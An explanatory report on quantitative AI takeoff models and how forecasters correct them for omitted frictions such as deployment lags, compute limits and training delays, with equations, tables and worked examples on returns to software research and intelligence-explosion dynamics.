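# Correcting AI takeoff models for the frictions they leave out

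## What takeoff models calculate and what they assume

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a large economic impact to matching or far exceeding humans at nearly all cognitive work. Alan Turing and I. J. Good were already writing about machines that could design better machines in the 1950s and 1960s. In recent years, researchers have tried to estimate how long takeoff would last, using quantitative models that borrow most of their mathematics from growth economics. Each modeller picks a start point and an end point, takes certain facts and guesses about AI research as inputs, and calculates the time between the two points.

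Real projects run into delays and costs that the equations leave out. Firms take time to adopt new tools, training an AI system takes months, and governments sometimes intervene. A friction is a delay, cost or limit that makes progress slower than the model's output, and an accelerant is an omitted factor that would make progress faster. Forecasters have to decide how to handle both.

### Inputs and outputs

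Takeoff models use much the same inputs: compute, meaning the hardware that trains and runs AI systems; research labour, which is human at first and increasingly artificial; the money companies spend on compute and labour; and the returns to research, meaning how much progress one more unit of effort produces.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), combines most of these into a single quantity called effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. One calculation (a floating-point operation, or FLOP) with 2025 software might do the work of ten with 2020 software. For the largest training run, effective compute equals software quality, times the FLOP a dollar buys, times the dollars spent. Because these three factors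 multiply, their growth rates add. Dividing the required increase in effective compute by its yearly growth, both in orders of magnitude, gives the length of the takeoff. Davidson's best guess was that training AI to perform all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to perform 20% of them. He estimated that human investment alone would raise effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, so the 10,000-fold increase (four orders of magnitude) would take about eight years.

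That calculation assumes AI does none of the research. Once AI starts to help, progress speeds up, and in Davidson's simulations this help cut the crossing time by a factor of about 2.5.

Takeoff models usually calculate the number of years between two capability milestones. They also produce calendar dates and growth rates, such as how fast software or world output would be doubling two years before full automation.

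This report refers repeatedly to three models. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which the research institute Epoch AI coded, simulates software research, hardware research and spending on training runs while AI takes over a growing share of the work. Its main output is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. Epoch AI's own model, described in *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), combines an account of how investment produces effective compute, an account of which tasks AI can automate, and a model of the whole economy. It projects investment, automation and economic growth over time, and users can change its settings in an online sandbox. The AI Futures Model, built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, extrapolates the length of coding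 tasks that AI can complete until it reaches an automated coder, meaning AI that can replace all of an AI project's coders. It then calculates how quickly AI would improve at choosing and interpreting experiments, up to superintelligence.

Since the milestones differ, a three-year takeoff in one model and a three-year takeoff in another are not the same prediction.

### The feedback loop

All of these models contain a loop from AI to AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe it in two steps: AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it further. Like many growth economists, they write the speed of software progress as

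dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of software and E is effective research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress extra labour buys, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that runs twice as efficiently supports twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of software becomes proportional to A^(λ−β).

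The pace of later doublings depends on whether λ is larger than β. Researchers compare the two with the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of research input more than doubles software efficiency. That supplies more than enough new AI researchers to complete the next doubling in the same time, so the doublings speed up. If r is below 1, it supplies too few, and the doublings slow down.

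Chan and colleagues average published estimates from three subfields of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling then takes 2^(−0.39), or about 76%, as long as the one before it. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double training efficiency. The table compares their case with two others that use the same equation and first doubling time.

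| λ and β | r | First four doublings, in months | Nine doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 and 1.01 | 1.39 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 | about 17 months |
| 1.00 and 1.00 | 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | about 40 months |
| 0.80 and 1.00 | 0.8 | 4.5, 5.2, 5.9, 6.8 | about 75 months |

Nine doublings make software 512 times better in every row. By the end of them, software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start if r is 1.39, and less than a third as fast if r is 0.8. The fast case cannot continue forever. Its doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 19 months, which Chan and colleagues take as a sign that the equation breaks down at the extreme. Some problems must be solved in a particular order, and hardware can only run so fast, so r must fall below 1 at some point, though nobody knows how far off that point is.

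The table also starts from today's pace, but progress might jump when AI takes over research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models this initial speed-up with a separate parameter from the returns to research. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in a lay account of Davidson's model, quotes a calculation that shows where the jump comes from. If 20,000 good researchers double the quality of software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If the work is 100 times harder by the time AI can do it, a doubling takes 4 million. A developer that had spent four months training such an AI, using the equivalent of 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, could then run about 100 million copies on a tenth of the same hardware. Dividing 4 million researcher-years among 100 million copies gives about two weeks for the next doubling, though the quoted text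 gives about a month. The calculation generously assumes that all the copies can work in parallel without duplicating effort, whereas Davidson's full model includes a penalty for duplication.

Until AI can do every task, the tasks left to people slow the feedback loop. Davidson considers a case where AI takes over half of all tasks. People move to the other half, and output at least doubles. Output on the automated half can then grow much further because AI copies are plentiful, but the human half limits how much this raises total output. On his best guess at the strength of the bottleneck, even unlimited AI labour multiplies output by only another factor of four. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between two and eight, and automating a fifth of them multiplies it by between about 1.2 and 2. He applies the same logic to research.

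### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson's milestones are defined by the tasks AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone has automated them. By his definition, AI can "readily" automate a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their workflows and could finish them within a year by making them a priority. There must also be enough chips to run the AI in place of everyone who now does the task. The model therefore estimates the timing of a capability takeoff. The matching change in the economy, an impact takeoff, may follow a different schedule.

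Davidson expects AI's economic impact to lag behind its capabilities, because people are cautious and deployment takes time, though competition may shorten the delay where the stakes are high. He warns that his model's growth rates for world output are probably too high for this reason. The lag would also delay some milestones more than others. AI that could automate 20% of tasks corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year of extra output, on the reasoning that about half of a $100 trillion world economy pays for human labour. Slow adoption would postpone the day when AI actually adds $10 trillion much more than the day when a laboratory has AI powerful enough to overpower humanity, since that system need not be in wide commercial use. Davidson therefore thinks the time between those two events could be many years shorter than his model implies, and the second might even come first. Very capable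 AI might also remove the remaining delays itself, in which case most of the economic impact would arrive late and suddenly.

So a friction that slows the spread of AI through the economy may require a large correction to a forecast of economic growth but hardly any to a forecast of capabilities.

### What "three years" depends on

The median run of the Full Takeoff Model took about three years. That figure is a conditional output, meaning what the model predicts if its assumptions hold, including the assumption that nothing it omits matters. An all-things-considered forecast is the set of probabilities a forecaster holds after allowing for everything, including the chance that the model is wrong. Davidson published both, in separate tables. His three-year median also covers only runs in which AI could automate all cognitive tasks before 2100, which excludes at least a tenth of the runs.

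Four kinds of condition hide behind such a number: omitted processes, a structure that may be wrong, an assumed policy, and uncertain parameters.

Davidson left out the lag between developing and deploying AI, the time people need to move to new work once AI has taken over their old tasks, and the supply of training data. He also assumed smooth progress, though a sudden jump in capabilities would speed up takeoff. GATE also omits training data, along with any productivity growth that does not come from AI. The small loop above omits the time needed to train models. Its third doubling takes 2.6 months, but Chan and colleagues note that a single large training run can last three months or more. Doublings can come that fast only if developers find most of their gains in other ways, such as improving an existing model after its main training.

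A wrong structure can do more damage, because it can reverse the answer. The equation for the loop includes research labour but not compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) includes both, with a parameter σ (the elasticity of substitution) for how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, the condition for explosive growth is still r > 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips limits research effort however many AI researchers there are, and an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu point out that if β were negative, human researchers alone could set off an explosion. Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β meet the condition for explosive growth if σ is above 1 but not if it is below 1.

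Some changes to a model's structure affect its results less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates efficiency, the research output of a unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. An explosion requires returns above 1 on each. Returns on efficiency exceed 1 in 56% of the simulated cases, and returns on both exceed 1 in 49%, so the capability requirement lowers the share by seven points. The model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it leaves out the shortage of compute for experiments that Whitfill and Wu examine.

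Modellers also assume a policy, often without stating it as a number. Davidson's estimates, including his personal ones, exclude an unusually large effort to slow down out of concern about catastrophic risk, such as delaying deployment by more than six months. The basic version of GATE assumes that a single planner with perfect foresight controls all investment and maximises the value of consumption over time. Chan and colleagues urge governments to prepare ways of pacing automated research. If a government slowed research in this way, a capability forecast could be wrong even if it described the technology correctly.

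Uncertain parameters are the only kind of condition that modellers routinely handle. They use Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with randomly drawn parameters and reporting the distribution of results. Davidson's team ran theirs 10,000 times, drawing each parameter from a range between a conservative and an aggressive value and redrawing whenever a combination implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. The method suits a quantity like r. In Tadepalli's table of published estimates, the central value is 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models, and the uncertainty range for most of the estimates includes 1. Some of the errors may also be systematic. Chan and colleagues point out that the historical data come from years when compute was growing fast, which probably makes r look higher than it would be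 with a fixed stock of chips. They also note that most estimates ignore gains made after a model's initial training, which would make r look too low.

A Monte Carlo run explores only the ranges and the equations that its builder wrote down. Tadepalli is plain about this: 49% is the share of draws that produce an explosion, from input ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and is not the probability of one. Widening the ranges does nothing about a process that the equations lack. Forecasters deal with what remains by other methods, here in the order in which they would normally come up:

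- Check which frictions the model's historical data already reflect, since correcting for those again would be double counting.
- Add a fixed delay, a set amount of time, or apply a stretch factor, which multiplies every duration.
- Build adjustment costs into the model, so that a faster expansion of investment or of the chip stock costs more.
- Mix the model's distribution with an outside view, a forecast from the record of similar past cases.
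- Shift the results by judgement and publish the shifted figures beside the originals.
- Put weights on different scenarios, and pool the forecasts of several models.
- Ask experts how large the frictions are.

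## Finding which frictions still need a correction

To correct a takeoff model, a forecaster has to know what the model leaves out and whether each omission makes the predicted takeoff too fast or too slow. The forecaster also has to check the data used to set the parameters, because that data can already reflect a friction that the equations leave out.

### Omissions and their directions

In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson lists the main things the Full Takeoff Model leaves out and says which way most of them would shift its results. The last two rows of the table come from his longer *Takeoff speeds report*.

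| Omission | Effect on takeoff | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lag between developing and deploying AI | Mostly slower | Early systems start to help with research and attract investment later than the model implies |
| Time for people to move to new work | Slower | Fewer people work on improving AI than the model assumes |
| Training data and environments | Either | Slower if good data takes long to gather, faster if developers can expand it quickly |
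| Sudden jumps in capability | Faster | A jump could carry AI across even a wide gap between 20% and full automation |
| Incentives to invest | No direction given | Davidson sets the growth of investment by rough assumption |
| AI doing research outside software and hardware | Somewhat faster | New technology adds to economic growth |
| Automated tasks making neighbouring tasks easier to automate | Fewer very fast and fewer very slow takeoffs | AI finds a task easier once people have standardised the work around it |

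If AI takes longer to reach its users, early systems contribute less and later milestones are delayed. Davidson doubts that this deployment lag is long inside AI research or chip production, because customers never see those uses, so they face less regulation and distrust. The lag may also be longer for weak systems than for strong ones, which would shorten the impact takeoff. Suppose AI can automate 20% of tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2035, and firms need four years to deploy the weaker systems but only one year to deploy the stronger ones. The capability takeoff then lasts five years, while the impact takeoff lasts two, from 2034 to 2036.

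A single multiplier cannot correct for some omissions, because they change the shape of the forecast distribution rather than speeding up or slowing down every forecast. Davidson gives about a 6% chance of a jump, somewhere around the human range of ability, worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Allowing for such a jump would leave most forecasts unchanged and make a few much shorter. The neighbouring-task effect narrows the distribution from both ends. It makes sudden full automation harder, because no neighbouring tasks have been standardised yet, and it makes a gradual spread easier.

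AI's help with general research has an accelerating effect, but Davidson thinks it is small at first. Doubling the inputs to production doubles output right away, while doubling the inputs to research only doubles the rate at which technology improves, which takes years to double output.

Which frictions still need a correction also depends on the model. The Full Takeoff Model treats human investment in more detail than Davidson's eight-year calculation and includes additional bottlenecks. It gives about 12 years without AI's own contribution and five with it. A forecaster would be right to correct the eight-year figure for those bottlenecks, but correcting the full model for them would count them twice. In *GATE*, some frictions are optional, so the list depends on the user's settings.

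### A test for double counting

A friction is already inside a parameter if it meets three conditions:

- It acted during the period that the data come from.
- It acted on the quantity that the parameter measures.
- It will be as strong in the future as it was then.

If a friction meets the first two conditions but its strength will change, only the change needs a correction.

Suppose that software efficiency has been growing threefold a year, and that queues for computing time held research to 80% of the speed it would otherwise have had. A forecaster expects the queues to lengthen and hold research to 60%. It is tempting to multiply the observed growth by 0.6, but that growth took place at 80% speed, so the right multiplier is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. In general,

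future log growth = observed log growth × (future speed ÷ past speed)

The multiplier applies to the logarithm of the growth factor because a friction makes the same research take longer. At half speed, a year's work takes two years, so threefold growth a year becomes threefold growth every two years, or about 1.73-fold a year.

| Correction | Multiplier on log growth | Growth per year | Years to a 100-fold gain |
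|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.00x | 4.2 |
| For the change in the friction | 0.75 | 2.28x | 5.6 |
| For the whole future friction | 0.6 | 1.93x | 7.0 |

The correct adjustment adds 1.4 years, and the mistaken one adds 2.8. If the queues stayed as they were, no correction would be needed, even though they keep speed a fifth below its potential. If they disappeared, log growth would rise by a quarter and efficiency would grow 3.95-fold a year. Extrapolating from years when a friction was present underestimates growth after the friction ends.

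Only the ratio of the two speeds matters, so a forecaster does not need to know how fast research would run without friction. An estimate that the queues will reduce the present speed by another quarter is enough.

The condition about quantity is easy to overlook. Hospitals have been slow to adopt AI for years, but a trend in software efficiency does not reflect that slow adoption, because hospitals do not write the software. A forecast of medical output built on that trend would need the full correction for slow adoption.

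A growth trend may not yet reflect a recent friction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have cancelled $85 billion worth over three years. The world's stock of AI chips still grew about 3.3-fold a year. That figure probably reflects few of the recent cancellations, because data centres take time to build and most projects cancelled in 2026 would have opened later. A forecaster who relies on the trend may therefore still need to correct for local opposition.

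### Frictions that Davidson's parameters already contain

Davidson's definition of "readily" already allows a year for changes to workflows, so if firms need three years, a forecaster should correct only for the other two. The same lag at the start and end of an impact takeoff would shift its dates without changing its length.

Davidson also uses the difficulty of reorganising work as evidence about capabilities. If partly automating a job is troublesome, AI that makes it worthwhile must be nearly good enough to do the whole job. He therefore lowered his estimate of the gap in effective compute between 20% and full automation, which made his takeoff faster. A forecaster who lengthens the takeoff because workflows are slow to change might not notice that this friction has already shortened it.

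Davidson's model also already accounts for the time it takes to build chip factories. He guesses that world spending on AI chips will double about every three years once investors recognise AI's potential, partly because factories take time to build. The model also includes an explicit delay between hardware research and the production of leading chips. A further correction for construction time would be justified only if factories take longer to build than he assumed.

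His figure for software progress also includes an allowance. Most measurements in particular fields suggested that algorithms doubled in efficiency every one to two years. He assumed 2.5 years, on the cautious view that algorithms for training very general AI improve more slowly than algorithms for a narrow benchmark. For anyone who shares that caution, the 2.5-year figure needs no further correction.

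Davidson applied the test when he set up his Monte Carlo runs. He took his distribution for the compute needed to train fully general AI from Bio Anchors, a framework for estimating such requirements. When a draw implied too much automation today, he redrew everything except the training requirements. Bio Anchors had already raised those because nobody seemed close to training such a system, so redrawing them would have counted the same observation twice and raised them again. The redrawing still lowered the median gap between 20% and full automation from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

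### What an estimate of r contains

A constant friction does not change the returns to software research, r. Cunningham and colleagues show that when software efficiency grows at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. If meetings always waste a tenth of every researcher's time, effective effort still doubles when the staff doubles, and the long-run growth rate of software is the same. Lowering r to allow for the meetings would therefore be a mistake. The slowdown they cause is already included in the observed pace of progress, such as the 4.5 months that Chan and colleagues use for the first doubling in the feedback loop.

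A friction that worsens as software improves lowers r. For example, if each generation of AI needed longer experiments than the last, this would show up in the estimate of r as ideas getting harder to find.

Estimates of r can also include accelerants, such as growth in compute, which probably inflates them. Davidson's estimate from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, was r = 2.9, but he said that it might be 1.45 with compute held fixed. Software progress accelerates at either value, but with β = 1, each doubling of software takes about 27% as long as the previous one if r is 2.9, and about 73% as long if it is 1.45.

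Figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect allow a rough calculation of how much r depends on whether compute counts as research effort. The calculation assumes that each year software efficiency triples, research staff doubles and the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold. Salaries make up a third of research costs and compute the rest. Counting only staff as research effort gives r = ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.58. If both inputs are weighted by their share of costs, effort grows about 2.8-fold a year and r is about 1.07.

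Now suppose that the supply of chips stops growing while the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software efficiency. Only a third of research effort is growing, so the number to compare with 1 is about 0.36, and progress slows down. This calculation assumes constant cost shares, and the number would be higher if better software also reduced the compute each experiment needs. Even so, the same data suggest an explosion if we count only researchers and a slowdown if we include a fixed supply of chips.

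Recent estimates therefore mean little without a note of what was fixed and what was growing.

| Source | Estimate | What was fixed |
|---|---|---|
| *GATE* (2025) | r of 1.25 by default | Nothing: investment grows within the model |
| Chan and colleagues (2026), from historical data on three fields of AI research | r of 1.2 to 1.9 | Compute in the forecast, but not in the historical data |
| Cunningham and colleagues (2026) | r of about 1 | Nothing in the data: staff and compute each grew about threefold a year |
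| Tadepalli (2026) | 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22) | Human researchers and physical compute |

Estimates of how fast software efficiency grows differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year, a 2024 estimate for the main training stage. Other figures they cite range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If research effort grows threefold a year, these figures imply an r between about 0.4 and 2.1. In Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth. A forecaster could get a friction exactly right and still be far off because of an error in the parameter it modifies.

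### What the time-horizon trend contains

The AI Futures Model starts from a trend in time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. According to Tadepalli, the time horizon of the leading systems has doubled every four to seven months.

Developers released these models after hiring staff, waiting for chips, running failed experiments and finishing long training runs. A trend across release dates should therefore already include those delays at their past strength, so correcting for them again would count them twice. The trend shows only their combined effect, not the size of each delay. The delays will not all change in the same way. Hiring should matter less once AI does most of the research, while waiting for experiments may matter more.

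The trend also includes fast growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. With software efficiency growing threefold a year, compute accounts for nearly 60% of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. If the horizon depended only on effective compute and training compute stopped growing, the trend would slow to about 42% of its pace, and a four-month doubling time would become nine and a half months. This large correction belongs in any forecast that assumes a fixed supply of chips, but not in one where compute keeps growing as before.

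A forecaster may also double count an accelerant, the help that AI already gives researchers. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in early 2026 said that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Such self-reports are hard to interpret, but the recent trend probably already includes some of that help. If AI made research 1.5 times as fast during the period behind the trend, and a later system makes it three times as fast as it would be without AI, the forecaster should double the trend's pace. Tripling it would count the earlier help twice.

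### Limits that have not yet taken effect

Some frictions have not yet taken effect, so historical data does not reflect them. Correcting for these frictions does not count them twice, so they need a full correction.

A shortage of training compute may be a friction that still needs a correction. Researchers usually treat capability C as the product of software efficiency A and training compute T, so C = A × T, and calculate software efficiency as the growth in capability that extra compute does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues also consider an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough compute to use them.

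While T is larger than A, the two equations give identical results, so both would fit data from those years equally well. They differ once A exceeds T. If A and T are both 100, both equations give a capability of 10,000. If software (A) then doubles while compute (T) stays fixed, capability rises to 20,000 under the usual equation but stays at 10,000 under the alternative.

Some evidence points in this direction. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models and 1.5-fold at small scale. But developers may have concentrated on algorithms that suit large amounts of compute because they expected to have it. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for other improvements, and the limit on progress would be weaker than past rates suggest.

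The evidence on compute for experiments is no firmer. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily researchers can replace that compute with labour, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Chan and colleagues say the answer depends on whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that software progress alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at a large scale, though in some cases they can already extrapolate from very small ones.

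Data is a clearer example of a friction whose strength will change. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. A trend from the years when text was plentiful leaves out that shortage but includes some of the remedies, since developers already train models for mathematics and coding on problems whose answers a computer can check. The correction should therefore be larger for a field like biology, where feedback comes slowly from the physical world, than for AI research.

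AI could also cause a slowdown that past data would not show if it helps with some processes much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, where the total compute used is the sum of what each one uses. If each process used half the compute at the start, and AI greatly improves one but not the other, total efficiency can at most double. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall. A model fitted to past data would not predict the stall, because people worked on both processes during that period.

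### How strong the feedback is now

A forecaster also needs to know how much AI currently speeds up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three quantities: the return to research, the extra research effort from more capable AI, and the extra capability from more efficient software. Progress accelerates without more people or chips if the product exceeds 1.

They put the return to research at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They find that the index rises about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume better software has the same effect. The product therefore exceeds 1 if one more point on the index adds at least 15% to research effort.

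The available evidence falls short of this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is very likely too high, which would make the true value even lower, but they expect that value to rise as AI gets better at research.

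The conclusion depends heavily on r, the return to research. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year and research effort still grows threefold, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. But the tenfold estimate dates from 2026, when AI was probably already doing a growing share of research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Dividing recent software growth by an older growth rate for effort would credit some of the progress from AI labour to r, and the feedback calculation would then count that labour again.

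## Fixed delays and slower growth rates

For each friction that still needs a correction, the simplest options are a fixed delay and a stretch factor. If a model gives a takeoff of T years, a delay of d years turns it into T + d, and a stretch factor of k turns it into kT, which is the same as dividing every growth rate by k.

The choice between a fixed delay and slower growth matters most when the model without frictions predicts the fastest takeoffs. In Open Philanthropy's published Monte Carlo results for the Full Takeoff Model, one takeoff in ten lasts less than 0.8 years, half last less than 2.9, and one in ten lasts more than 12.5. The table shows these figures with a one-year delay and, separately, with the stretch factor that gives the same median.

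| Takeoff in the model | Model's figure, in years | One year added | Multiplied by 1.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth percentile | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Median | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Ninetieth percentile | 12.5 | 13.5 | 16.8 |

The delay more than doubles the length of the fast takeoff, while the stretch factor adds a third. A one-year delay also rules out every takeoff shorter than a year, so a forecaster should add a fixed delay only if nobody could skip the step that causes it. If somebody might skip it, the forecaster can sample the delay along with the other parameters and give it some chance of being zero. Davidson chose a stretch of about 30% for his own forecast.

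### Delays outside and inside the loop

Suppose a law requires a three-month review before a company releases a new model to the public. The company's researchers can use the model in the meantime, so work on its successor continues as before. The review postpones each release by three months but does not slow the feedback loop, so T + d is the right correction.

If the law also forbids the company to use the model internally until the review is over, each generation must wait before it can help build the next. The total delay then depends on how many generations the takeoff needs. With eight generations, the reviews add up to 24 months.

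Training time works in the same way. An AI system cannot help with research until its developers have trained it, so each cycle of a loop that runs through new generations of AI includes at least one training run.

### The growth rate with a delay inside the loop

Let x be the amount of research AI can do on a fixed stock of chips, and suppose better AI raises x at a speed proportional to x. Without a delay, dx/dt = g × x, so x grows exponentially at rate g. If g is 2 a year, x doubles every 4.2 months.

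Now suppose that an improvement needs τ years of training before it adds to the research effort. Progress at time t depends on the AI that was available τ years earlier:

dx/dt = g × x(t − τ)

To find the new growth rate, call it s and try the solution x = e^(st). The left side becomes s × e^(st), and the right side becomes g × e^(s(t − τ)). Dividing both by e^(st) leaves

s = g × e^(−sτ)

Since s appears on both sides, the equation is usually solved numerically. With g = 2 and a delay of half a year, s is about 1.13, because 2 × e^(−0.567) is also about 1.13.

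| g, per year | Doubling time without a delay | s with a half-year delay | Doubling time with the delay | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.6 months | 0.41 | 20.4 months | 1.2x |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.13 | 7.3 months | 1.8x |
| 20 | 13 days | 3.49 | 2.4 months | 5.7x |
| 200 | 1.3 days | 6.77 | 1.2 months | 30x |

Raising g from 2 to 20 makes the loop without a delay ten times as fast, but the delayed loop only about three times as fast. When g is large, s rises roughly with the logarithm of g. An inside delay therefore acts like a stretch factor that grows with the speed of the model, so no single value of k can represent it in both slow and fast runs. The doubling time can be shorter than the delay because the equation allows training runs to overlap, with new improvements continually entering training.

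The equation assumes that an improvement contributes nothing during the half-year delay, but in practice some improvements are useful sooner than others. If the waits follow an exponential distribution with the same average, so that short waits are the most common, the growth rate s solves s + τs² = g instead. That gives 1.24 a year for g = 2 and 5.40 for g = 20, so a tenfold increase in g makes growth more than four times as fast.

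Forecasters can also count an inside delay twice. Suppose that AI research already runs on this loop, with a half-year delay, and that x has been growing at 1.13 a year, which implies that g is 2. If a change in methods then makes each AI researcher ten times as productive, g rises to 20 and the growth rate rises to 3.49. A forecaster who multiplied the observed rate by ten and put 11.3 into the equation as g would get 2.80, because the observed rate already reflected the delay.

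### Why a delay removes the singularity

The fast version of the feedback loop reaches infinity after about 19 months, which is called a finite-time singularity. A fixed delay inside the loop, however short, removes the singularity.

The loop had the form dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is software quality and E is research effort. Setting β at 1 and λ at 1.39 keeps the gap of 0.39 between them that Chan and colleagues' averages imply. If effort depends on the AI that finished training τ months ago, the equation becomes

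dA/dt = g × A(t − τ)^1.39

If the delay is three months, the right side of the equation during the first three months depends only on AI that existed before the start. That AI has a finite quality, so A rises by a finite amount. During the next three months, the right side depends on what happened in the first three, so the rise is finite again. Repeating this step shows that A is finite at every future date.

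If the delayed loop starts at the same speed as the undelayed loop, and AI quality was constant before the start, its software is about 12 times better after 19 months, when the undelayed loop reaches infinity. The nine doublings take about 34 months instead of 17. Progress still accelerates. The first doubling takes about six months and the ninth about two, and the doublings keep getting shorter until some other limit stops them.

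Applying the delay here does not count it twice, because the 4.5 months for the first doubling come from a period when people did most of the research, and people could use what they had learned without waiting for a training run.

### Forethought's estimates of the cost of retraining

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is a rough research note on how much training time would slow a software intelligence explosion, a period of accelerating software progress after AI takes over AI research. It measures acceleration by the number of times software must double before the pace of progress doubles, so a lower number means faster acceleration. Forethought's best estimate is about five, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. In the feedback loop above, this number is 1/(λ − β), so Chan and colleagues'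 averages give about 2.6.

With retraining, each cycle consists of improving the software and then training a new AI with it. The pace of the cycle doubles only if both steps take half as long. Developers can halve the training time by using a doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable system with half the compute, instead of a more capable one with the same compute. This uses up one software doubling, so the pace of progress doubles after six software doublings instead of five, or after two instead of one in a very aggressive scenario.

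The added time can be calculated from the loop's arithmetic. The table shows the time until the model's software becomes infinitely good, in multiples of the first doubling time, assuming retraining does not change the first doubling.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Time without retraining | Time with retraining | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, or 11 with retraining | 14.9 | 16.4 | 10% |
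| 5, or 6 with retraining | 7.7 | 9.2 | 19% |
| 2, or 3 with retraining | 3.4 | 4.8 | 42% |
| 1, or 2 with retraining | 2.0 | 3.4 | 71% |

Forethought's own figure for its best estimate is about 20%. The analysis treats the two steps as sequential, although developers keep improving software while a model trains. When the note was written, training runs took about three months, and leading models were released one to two years apart.

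Forethought also built a toy model in which retraining takes much more compute. It starts just after a 100-day training run of 10^29 FLOP has produced an AI that can do all AI research, when software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025. With retraining, half of the compute goes to research and half to further training. Without retraining, all of it goes to research and every improvement takes effect at once, as a better prompt or a more efficient way of running the AI might.

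The next table shows the months until software becomes infinitely good. The rows also differ in their starting pace. If cognitive labour were held constant, software would first double in 1.4 months in the top row and 0.5 months in the bottom one.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
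| 2 | 3 | 10 | Not reported |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

A 100-day run multiplies the time by 3 to 3.5 in every row, and a 30-day run by 2 to 2.5. A stretch factor would summarise these results better than a fixed delay, since the time added by a 100-day run ranges from about 3 to 19 months. Waiting for training explains only part of the slowdown. Halving the compute for research also halves the speed of research, which on its own would double the time.

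Software still becomes infinite in the version with retraining because the toy model has no fixed delay, so each better algorithm immediately makes the continuing training more effective. The AI improves slowly at first because its original training still makes up most of the total. After 60 days, each unit of compute adds four times as much effective training as at the start, but the total has grown by only about 60%. In Ege Erdil's version, developers must train each new model from scratch.

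The 20% and the threefold slowdown come from different assumptions about the years before full automation. The 20% applies if AI takes over research gradually and developers shorten their training runs along the way, so that runs are already short when progress becomes very fast. The toy model assumes that training still takes 100 days when full automation arrives. The delay equation gives a similar result for a 100-day delay, which slows growth by a factor of about 2.5 if software would otherwise double every month. A 30-day delay slows it by a factor of about 1.6.

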